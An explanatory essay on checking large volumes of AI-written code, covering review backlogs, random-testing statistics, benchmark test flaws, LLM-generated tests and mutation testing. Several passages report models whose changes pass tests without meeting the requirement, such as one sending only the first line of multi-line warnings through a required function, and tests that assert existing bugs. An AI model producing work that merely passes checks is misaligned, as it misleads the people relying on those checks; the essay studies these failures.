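# How to check large volumes of machine-generated code when human review cannot keep pace

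## Why can people no longer read all the code that machines write?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed edit to a program before it becomes part of the product. Most software companies and open-source projects use it alongside automated tests, and it works as long as reviewers can keep up with the people writing the code. AI coding agents write code much faster than people do. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes a written instruction, edits the code, runs it and submits the result with little supervision. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports that agents were submitting more than 17 million proposed edits a month in June 2026 on GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus says that a competent developer writes a few hundred carefully considered lines a day, while a language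 model generates as many in seconds.

### The path of one change

Suppose the manager of an online shop wants orders over 50 euros to ship free. A programmer or an agent opens the shop's codebase (the whole body of its source code), finds the function that calculates the shipping fee, and adds a line that sets the fee to zero if the order total is greater than 50. The programmer or agent then submits the edit as one unit with a short description. GitHub calls this unit a pull request, Meta calls it a diff, and the neutral word is *change*.

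Submitting the change starts the automated tests. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, tests might check that shipping is free for a 60-euro order and costs 5 euros for a 40-euro order. A server runs the new tests and all the old ones, often thousands, because an edit to the shipping fee may break the invoices.

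Next a colleague reads the change. She may ask why the new line doesn't account for vouchers. The author revises it, and after a round or two the colleague approves it. The change then merges into the shared code, or "lands", as Meta's engineers say. Release usually happens in stages. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how new code at Meta goes out gradually, starting with a small trial called a canary release, while engineers watch the logs and are ready to roll the change back.

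Reading code takes someone who already knows the codebase, and a company has only so many people who do. Testing is easier to expand, because a company that wants to run ten times as many tests can rent more computers.

### More code and a longer queue

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), measures how agents affect this path. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' code submissions, tasks in the project tracker Jira, calendar entries and use of AI tools. The version updated on 14 November 2026 covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026, according to the summary in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

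Comparing firms that use agents with firms that do not would prove little, since the adopters may have been growing faster anyway. Chen and Stratton therefore use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose firm A adopts agents in March and goes from 100 changes a month to 140, while firm B, which has no agents yet, goes from 100 to 110 over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two differences:

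(140 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 30 changes a month.

The design is "staggered" because firms adopt at different times. The method lines each firm up on its own adoption date and compares it with firms that have not adopted by then, so a late adopter serves as a comparison for an early one. This assumes that A would have grown like B if it had never bought the tools. Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by noting that the security checks, legal approval and pilot projects involved in procurement take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth. That is reasonable, though a firm planning a big product push might also speed up its procurement.

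After a firm adopts agents, lines of code rise by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. The time from submission to approval rises by 56.1%, because changes wait longer for a reviewer and take longer to read. Reviewers also leave 38.6% more comments on each change. Finished work, which the economists measure as resolved tasks in Jira, rises by only 13.7%. They call that estimate borderline, and it is the least settled of these numbers, but in both versions of the paper code grew far more than finished work. In the August version, which used data up to March, Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in finished work and ruled out one above 12%. They also predicted how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no sign that tasks had simply become bigger.

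Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same narrowing. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, their developers raised coding activity by up to 180% with AI tools, but produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The three economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can stand in for another, and 0.25 is low. The textbook production formula shows how low. With machine effort M, human effort H and equal weights, which are chosen here only for illustration, output is

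Y = (½·M⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Start with M and H both at 1. Doubling M while H stays put raises output by about 21%. Making M infinite raises it by 26%, and there it stops. Other weights move the ceiling but do not remove it.

Adams and colleagues report a similar pattern at Meta. Over one year, the number of significant lines of code in each human-landed change grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month grew by 51%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the second increase. If the two growth rates can simply be multiplied, a developer now submits about three times as many lines as a year before (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). This estimate is rough because the first rate covers only changes that a person landed. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands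 waiting. Meta responded with a system that accepts certain low-risk changes without human review.

When changes arrive faster than a team can read them, the backlog keeps growing. A team that receives 30 changes a day and can read 20 has 200 unread after 20 working days and 400 after 40. Unless people send fewer changes, either the wait for review gets longer and longer or the team merges some code without fully reading it.

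He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, saw the second outcome at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers until April 2026. The volume of changes grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share of changes that engineers later undid did not rise, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

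How common this is remains in dispute. At the firms in the Harvard data, review became slower and drew more comments, and bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. Woodruff had written that most teams end up rubber-stamping, but withdrew the claim two days later after reading the paper, while noting that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but found the same in projects without agents, so agents may not be the cause. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of public projects, the share of merged agent changes without any human review fell from over half in mid-2025 towards the usual share for human-written changes,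 about 14%. Whether agent changes in that sample get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

It is well established that the amount of code arriving for review is growing, but not that human review has generally collapsed. Still, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents to a survey sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

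### What "correct" means

If machines are to take over some of the reading, someone has to tell them what to look for. A program is correct only relative to a *specification*, a statement of what the program should do. A specification may be a page of logic or a remark in a meeting, and it may leave out a great deal.

The shop manager specified in one sentence that orders over 50 euros ship free. The new line of code waives the fee when the total is greater than 50, so a customer who spends exactly 50.00 euros pays for shipping, as the sentence literally requires. If the manager meant "50 and up", the line is wrong, and nobody can discover that by studying the code. The sentence also doesn't cover vouchers or foreign addresses. An experienced programmer would probably have asked about these points. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) reports interviews with five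 practitioners, one of whom observed that language models do not push back in this way, so a weak specification passes straight into the code. He estimated that he now spent two thirds of his time refining specifications.

To test a program, one needs a way to decide whether its output for a given input is right. Software engineers call this a *test oracle*. For the shipping fee, the oracle is a number that a person can work out in their head, such as a fee of zero for a 60-euro basket. Often the right answer is much harder to find. Suppose the shop also has a program that plans the shortest route for a van with 200 deliveries. Checking that the route visits every address is easy, but the only sure way to check that no shorter route exists may be to solve the same problem the program was meant to solve. People can produce inputs far more easily than they can tell right outputs from wrong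 ones, a difficulty known as the *oracle problem*. Agents make it more pressing because they can produce test inputs as fast as they produce code.

Any check can fail in two ways. A *false accept* is a wrong program that passes the check. If the manager did mean "50 and up", the tests with 60 and 40 euros result in a false accept, because both pass even though the program is wrong. A *false alarm* is a correct program that the check flags as wrong. If an old test in the shop's collection still requires a 5-euro fee on an order of 60 euros, the new line will fail that test even though it does what the manager asked.

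Missed faults reach customers, false alarms take up reviewers' time, and both increase with volume. If 100 of 1,000 changes a month are faulty, a check that misses 20% of the faulty changes and flags 5% of the sound ones will stop 80 faults and miss 20. It will also flag 45 sound changes, so people will have 125 flagged changes to investigate, more than a third of them sound. If the volume triples and the check's error rates stay the same, 60 faults a month will reach customers, and the same few people will have 375 flagged changes to investigate. A stricter setting would let fewer faults through but flag more changes.

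No tool can get rid of both errors for every program, even by comparing each new program with one already known to be right. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs compute the same results as a given reference program and others don't, so no algorithm can correctly decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

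The theorem rules out only a tool that can answer the question for every program. A tool can still answer it for many particular programs, for restricted kinds of program, or for all inputs up to some size. Outside those limits, it has to accept some incorrect programs, flag some correct ones, or stop without an answer.

### What else reviewers were doing

Even a check that made no errors would replace only part of what the colleague's review of the shipping change did. She asked about vouchers and the author answered, so two people then knew how the fee worked, and the reason was on record under both their names. Treude and Baltes count review as one of five roles of a pull request. A pull request also bundles edits for merging, records why someone made a change, records who proposed and who approved it, and gives outsiders a way to contribute. Older research that they cite found that developers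 reviewed mainly to find defects and that spreading knowledge was an added benefit. Adams and colleagues add that authors at Meta keep to higher standards because they know a peer will look.

The loss of shared knowledge can stay hidden for a long time, because code that nobody understands may pass every test. An engineering manager told Stolze and Strässle that he could no longer change parts of a system because he could not trace why they were there. Another interviewee described such code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Five interviews are too few to establish how often this happens, but there is reason to take it seriously. Woodruff reports that in the Harvard data, someone already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. People become familiar with code partly by reviewing it, so a firm that cuts back on review today may have fewer people able to do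 it later.

It is easier to record who is accountable for a change than to record an understanding of it. The Linux kernel project now asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to changes made with AI tools, and the company Entire stores the agent's whole session, including prompts, next to the code. Such records might let a later reader work out why a change looks as it does. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents, of which 22 described the loss of this information as a problem, but none of those 22 tested whether keeping it helps reviewers find defects.

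## What does a passing test suite show?

A test suite is a project's whole collection of tests. When every test passes, the program has given the expected output on the inputs somebody chose. A team also wants to know how the program will do on other inputs. Statistics gives an exact answer in one special case, when the test inputs are a random sample of those the program will receive in use.

### How much random testing can rule out

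Call p the program's failure rate, meaning the probability that it gives a wrong output on an input from real use. If each test takes a fresh random input, the program passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose a team wants to rule out any failure rate of ε or more. A program that bad gets through all n tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The team chooses a small number δ, the risk of being fooled that it is willing to run, and requires

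(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With δ = 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence, ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 inputs that all pass. Ruling out one in a million takes about three million. For small ε the formula is approximately 3/ε, so ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of tests by only 2.3.

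Suppose again that the online shop's code charges shipping on an order of exactly 50.00 euros when the manager meant "50 and up", and that one order in 2,000 comes to that amount. The failure rate is then 0.0005, and 2,995 random orders will all miss the fault about 22% of the time. A tester who knows that faults tend to sit at thresholds tries 50.00 first and finds the fault with one test. Most test suites consist of inputs that people or models picked in this way, so the formula does not apply to them. A hand-picked suite can be far stronger or far weaker than a random one of the same size, so the number of tests alone is not enough to judge it. One way to measure a suite's strength is to plant small faults in copies of the program, called mutants, and count how many the suite catches.

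Even with random inputs, the result holds only if they are drawn as they occur in real use. Suppose the shop's engineers draw order totals uniformly from 0 to 200 euros, to the cent. Only one of the 20,001 possible totals is 50.00, so there is an 86% chance that all 2,995 tests miss it and pass. Real customers, however, add items to reach the free-shipping threshold. If 1% of orders total exactly 50.00, the shop charges that 1% wrongly while its engineers believe the error rate is below 0.1%. The calculation doesn't hold at all if attackers search for inputs that fail, or if an agent keeps revising the program until the same test inputs pass.

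The formula also assumes a correct test oracle. If the oracle detects only half of the wrong outputs, the team needs about twice as many tests for the same assurance. If whoever wrote the expected answers misread the manager's sentence in the same way as the programmer, the oracle accepts the wrong fee every time, and running more tests will not reveal the fault.

### From a passing result to a right program

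It is easy to misread 95% confidence as a 95% chance that the program is good. The figure only describes how rarely a bad program would get through. The share of good programs among those that pass also depends on how many were good to begin with, known as the base rate. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. Let π be the share of right programs among all those submitted, α the false-accept rate (the share of wrong programs that pass) and β the false-alarm rate (the share of right programs that fail). Then

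P(right | pass) = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α].

In the previous section's example, π was 90%, α 20% and β 5%. Of 1,000 changes, 855 sound and 20 faulty ones passed, so 97.7% of the passing changes were sound. If an agent gets only half of its changes right, the same check passes 475 sound and 100 faulty ones out of 1,000, so only 82.6% of the passing changes are sound. The table gives more combinations, all with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

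| Right before testing | Right among passes, if 5% of wrong programs pass | If 20% pass | If 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 82.6% | 65.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 34.5% | 17.4% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a program is right by (1 − β)/α, whatever those odds were before. In the example, this factor is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. If a less reliable author starts using a suite that worked well for careful programmers, a much larger share of the programs that pass may therefore be wrong, even though the tests haven't changed. A more reliable author has the opposite effect. The false-accept rate, α, can also change, because a model may make kinds of mistakes that the test writers didn't anticipate.

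### What maintainers made of changes that passed

To measure a false-accept rate, someone has to establish which programs are right without relying on the tests. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task consists of a resolved issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 Python projects on GitHub, and the code from before the fix. The agent writes a change, and the benchmark grades it with tests the agent has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass and should still pass after the change, which checks that it has not broken something else. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that three experts had each reviewed.

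In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared this grading with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the 500 tasks. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason.

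Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers accept its changes on 24%, its adjusted acceptance rate is 24/68, or 35%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even allowing for noise in the reviews, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed.

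The maintainers could reject a change because it failed to resolve the issue, broke other code, or was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons make a change a false accept in the strict sense, so the half that were rejected were not necessarily all wrong. The mix of reasons differed between models. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 mostly replaced test failures with complaints about code quality, and GPT-5 did markedly worse on quality than the Anthropic models. The size of the gap also varied by project, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, whose strictness may explain part of its gap.

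METR cautions that the result does not establish a limit on what the models can do, because each had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would normally get. The reviewers lacked their usual automated checks, and some may have recognised the old human changes. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The maintainers' scores appeared to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but that difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best when released.

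No model in the study is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which by late 2026 is several generations old. The closest thing to an update is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's experiments as a reason for basing the benchmark on maintainers' standards. More than 20 developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and marked some criteria as blocking, meaning that they would refuse a change that failed any of them. Such a change scores zero, and any other change earns points for the criteria it meets. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5% on a new version with larger tasks and stricter criteria (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026).

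One of the June tasks was to add a function, LOG_WARNING, and send every warning in the program through it. For warnings longer than one line, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output passes. But if someone later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line of each will arrive. The maintainer had made sending all warnings through the function a blocking criterion.

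FrontierCode does not replicate METR's study. The maintainers wrote their criteria in advance, and software, including language models, applied them, so nobody knows how often the maintainers would have agreed with the grades on actual changes. The scores are also points, not percentages of acceptable changes. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, but they describe it in one place as fewer false accepts and in another as fewer false accepts and false rejects.

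*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged agent changes and 5,044 human ones from the same popular open-source projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agent changes. If 10% of human changes needed fixing, for example, about 15% of agent changes would. Agents and people may have taken on different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference. The faults had still got past whatever tests and review the projects had.

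### Tests that are too weak and tests that are too strict

The SWE-bench tests come from real projects, where a programmer wrote them to confirm one particular fix, not to distinguish every right solution from every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to strengthen these tests. The models first added tests for code that the existing suite never ran, then wrote plausible but wrong changes and tests that reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 changes from the 30 best SWE-bench Verified submissions that had passed the original tests.

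One task concerned Django, a framework for building websites. The change had to give a database password to another program through an environment variable, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five changes passed this test without converting the password to text, but failed when Yu and colleagues tried a number as the password.

The 19.8% is the share of passing changes that were wrong, not the false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong changes that passed. Thirty submissions on 500 tasks make 15,000 changes, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, and so were the 2,184 passing changes that the new tests rejected, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong changes, a false-accept rate of about 36%. The rate would be higher if some of the changes that failed the original tests were right, and lower if the new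 tests rejected some good ones.

The new tests could be unfair. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues report that before the main evaluation they found tests tied to details of the human fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them. Earlier estimates of how often wrong changes pass were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing changes were wrong, and a manual review of 251 changes by an early agent in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. Wrong changes can also count as passes because of errors in reading the test results. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the software that read the test logs had missed many results, and *UTBoost* (2025) traced 79 wrong changes that counted as passes to this defect.

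OpenAI's audit of February 2026 examined the opposite error, in which tests reject correct code. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task about showing type hints in diagrams imported a helper function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description did not specify. One task for the SymPy mathematics library described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

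The 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. The 82 or so flawed tasks still make up 16% of all 500, well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI once estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. METR had assumed that the tests rejected almost no good changes, after finding such a rejection on only one of the 27 issues it checked, but it had not picked the issues at random.

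Strict tests also cast doubt on some passes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter in training, from a later version of Django. Passing that test was evidence of memorization and gave little indication of how the model would handle a new problem.

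In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) searched whole benchmarks for overly strict tests. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. When both models had to agree, they caught 89% of the tasks that human auditors had already found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of tasks known to be fine. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests in the flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks and regraded 2,186 changes that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Some of these may be wrong, since looser tests can also let bad changes pass. When a model had to loosen the tests in tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed changes passed.

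In February OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and in July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious ones. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and they arrived at 249, or 34.1%. The flaws were mainly of four kinds:

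- overly strict tests, which insist on details of implementation that the task leaves open;
- underspecified prompts, which omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer;
- misleading prompts, which point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests;
- low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete change passes.

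Of these flaws, only low-coverage tests let wrong changes through, and the two audits differed most on them. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (roughly 69 tasks), and the agents in only 4.1% (roughly 30). OpenAI says the agents labelled conservatively and missed overlapping problems. Another likely reason is that a bad change that passes leaves no error log to prompt an investigation, as a good change that fails would. If so, agents that audit tests will tend to overlook the weakness that matters most to a team planning to rely on those tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its labels, so outsiders can't examine the disagreement task by task.

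*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI has since repaired the benchmark, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the work. The team changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That is far more than OpenAI's 30%, but in 228 of them the team mostly adjusted the grading software. In 141 tasks, the tests had required something that the instructions never stated. For example, one task was to list the applications installed on a Mac, and the tests required the name "Sample", though the instructions, read literally, called for "Sample.app". No system had solved this task before the engineers added the missing rule to the instructions, but all five systems in the comparison solved it afterward.

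Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of tasks on the repaired set, so flaws in the benchmark may have caused nearly all of its remaining failures on the old set. It is less clear how many of the passing solutions are correct. In one task, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks with insufficient tests rather than writing stronger tests. They also confirmed that every remaining task's tests pass with the human fix and fail with an empty change, but this doesn't show whether the tests would reject a half-finished change.

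The same test suite can reject acceptable code and accept incomplete code. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) shows this by comparing grades for the same code changes before and after the tests were repaired. Three changes by Claude Opus 5.5 failed the old tests because they did not perform a text conversion that the task had never requested, and they passed the new tests. In a different task, a change cleaned up many of the places it was supposed to but left five untouched. It passed the old tests and failed the new ones.

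The two errors partly cancel in an overall score. On SWE-bench Verified, the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues lower the scores of the top 30 submissions by an average of 14.6 points, while Aggarwal and Hu calculate that fairer tests would raise the score of each of their top 30 by about 7 to 12 points. An overall score can therefore be roughly right even though many of the individual verdicts are wrong. That may be good enough for comparing models, but a team deciding whether to merge a particular change has to rely on a single verdict.

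## How can machines write tests that find real faults?

Across 160 popular GitHub repositories in 2025, an average of 63% of merged changes to production code touched no test file, according to an analysis that *ADAPT* (2026) cites. A language model can write the missing tests quickly. To find faults, though, the tests have to check what the code should do, and often the model's only description of that is the code itself.

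### Tests that copy the fault

Suppose a programmer asks a model to test an online shop's new shipping rule. The code sets the fee to zero when the total is greater than 50 euros, so the model writes a test that expects a 5-euro fee on an order of exactly 50.00 euros. The test passes. If the manager meant free shipping to start at 50 euros, the test requires the faulty behavior and will fail when someone corrects it.

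Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often models given buggy code write tests that assert the bug. They took 318 faulty methods (named blocks of code) from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects. Eleven models wrote tests from the faulty version of each method and, separately, from the fixed version, and the researchers ran every test on both. A test asserts the bug if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the fixed one, and exposes the bug if the results are reversed.

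One of the methods compares two pieces of text and should return "true" if their contents match. The faulty version returned "false" when it compared the string "abc" with the same letters in a StringBuilder, another Java type for text. A model given this version wrote a test that required "false".

Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy. They had the model describe what the method is meant to do, then asked for tests, supplying the description but not the code. The table gives averages over all models.

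| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |

Seeing the faulty code made a model about eight times as likely to write a test that treats the bug as correct behavior, and a third as likely to write one that exposes it. Adding a description hardly helped when the model could still see the code. When the model saw only the description, its tests exposed the bug in an average of 73 of the 318 methods, up from 45. Most of the bugs still went undetected, partly because some descriptions repeat the fault.

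Better models may not solve the problem. The models that wrote the largest share of bug-exposing tests when given fixed code also tended to write the largest share of bug-asserting tests when given faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72. But the models tested are all more than a year old, and nobody has repeated the comparison with the best models of late 2026.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) followed such tests through later code changes. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for the faulty versions. Depending on the project, 8–17% of its tests asserted the faulty behaviour as correct, and 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault. The usual tools would have discarded the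 revealing tests, because they treat any new test that fails as a bad one. Of the tests that asserted a fault, 83–91% still did so at the end of the period studied, up to 49 changes later. Most of the others no longer did because someone had rewritten the faulty code.

If a tool keeps only tests that pass on today's code, those tests can catch later regressions (faults that break something that used to work) but not a fault that is already there. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls this the "Regression Only Trap".

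### What coverage leaves out

A test generator also needs a way to tell which tests are useful. The traditional measure is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. A branch is one possible outcome of a decision, so a simple "if" statement has two.

Coverage-guided generation works in a loop. A tool runs the existing tests, lists the lines that none of them reached, and gives the model those lines along with a few existing tests to imitate. The model writes a test and the tool runs it. If the test fails or misses the target lines, the tool returns the result to the model, which tries again. The tool keeps a test that builds, passes and reaches new lines.

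*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's TestGen-LLM improved the tests of 11.5% of the classes it was applied to (a class is a unit of code that groups related methods). Engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations. ChaCo, the tool in *Change And Cover* (Pradel, 2026), writes tests for the lines of a new change that no existing test runs. Its tests have exposed two bugs in the scientific library SciPy, both since fixed.

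Coverage records that a line ran, but not whether any test checked the result. Suppose the shop manager has confirmed that she meant "50 and up", and the programmer has corrected the function:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total >= 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The shop's two tests, with orders of 60 and 40 euros, together run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. It would also be 100% if the tests called the function without checking its results. If a later edit turns ">=" back into ">", both tests still pass and coverage stays at 100%, but a customer who spends exactly 50.00 euros pays for shipping again.

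### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether the tests catch faults like this one. A tool makes a set of mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on all of them. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite has "killed" it, and otherwise the mutant survives. Here are five mutants of the shipping function:

| Change to the function | Fee for 60 euros (should be 0) | Fee for 40 euros (should be 5) | Outcome |
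|---|---|---|---|
| "fee = 5" becomes "fee = 6" | 0 | 6 | killed |
| "fee = 0" becomes "fee = 1" | 1 | 5 | killed |
| ">=" becomes "<" | 5 | 0 | killed |
| ">=" becomes ">" | 0 | 5 | survives |
| "50" becomes "51" | 0 | 5 | survives |

The suite kills three of the five mutants, a mutation score of 60%. A third test, which checks that an order of exactly 50.00 euros ships free, kills the other two and raises the score to 100% without running any new lines of code. The score still depends on which mutants the tool generated. A sixth mutant, with 49 in place of 50, would survive all three tests until someone added a test with an order of, say, 49.99 euros.

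Some mutants can never be killed. If the last line becomes "return abs(fee)", the function returns the absolute value of the fee. The fee is always 0 or 5, so the result is the same for every order. This is an *equivalent mutant*: its text differs from the original but its behaviour does not. Equivalent mutants should not count against a suite, so

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

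Rice's theorem implies that no tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, so either a person inspects the surviving mutants or the team accepts a score that is somewhat too low. Running the tests on every mutant also takes a lot of computing time. Charoosaei and colleagues generated 60,780 mutants from their 145 changes.

High coverage and mutation scores are informative only if the tests were generated from correct code. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen compared the same 11 models again. When the models were given correct code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage and mutation scores also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of about 0.86 for each measure. Among different suites by the same model, the correlations were weak. When the models were given faulty code, coverage did not predict whether their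 tests exposed the fault. Mutation testing didn't apply, because it requires a suite that passes, and a test that exposes an existing fault fails.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five AI models, selecting faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered. From a pool of model-written tests, they then built suites that matched the whole pool's line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. With each measure, the suites triggered about a third of the faults, meaning that the faulty program gave a different output from a correct one. But they detected only 1–2% of the faults, because the tests rarely stated the right expected output.

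These faults were deliberately hard, but most of the faults the models made were easy to catch. Still, the models were much better at finding inputs that expose faults than at producing the correct outputs, which is the oracle problem again. When a model wrote the expected outputs from the task description without seeing the code, detection improved by only about 6.6 percentage points on average.

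### Meta's ACH

Traditional tools make mutants by fixed rules, such as swapping ">=" for ">", and few of these resemble the faults a company worries about most. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener) that starts from a particular worry. It works in five steps:

1. Engineers supply a text about a concern. In the first deployment, this was a privacy fault that Meta had found during development.
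2. A language model reads a class and its existing tests, and writes a version of the class with a similar fault.
3. Software discards the mutant if it does not build, or if an existing test already catches it.
4. Software removes mutants identical to the original, and the model judges whether each of the others behaves differently from it.
5. For each remaining mutant, the model writes tests meant to pass on the original class and fail on the mutant. Software runs them on both and keeps only those that do.

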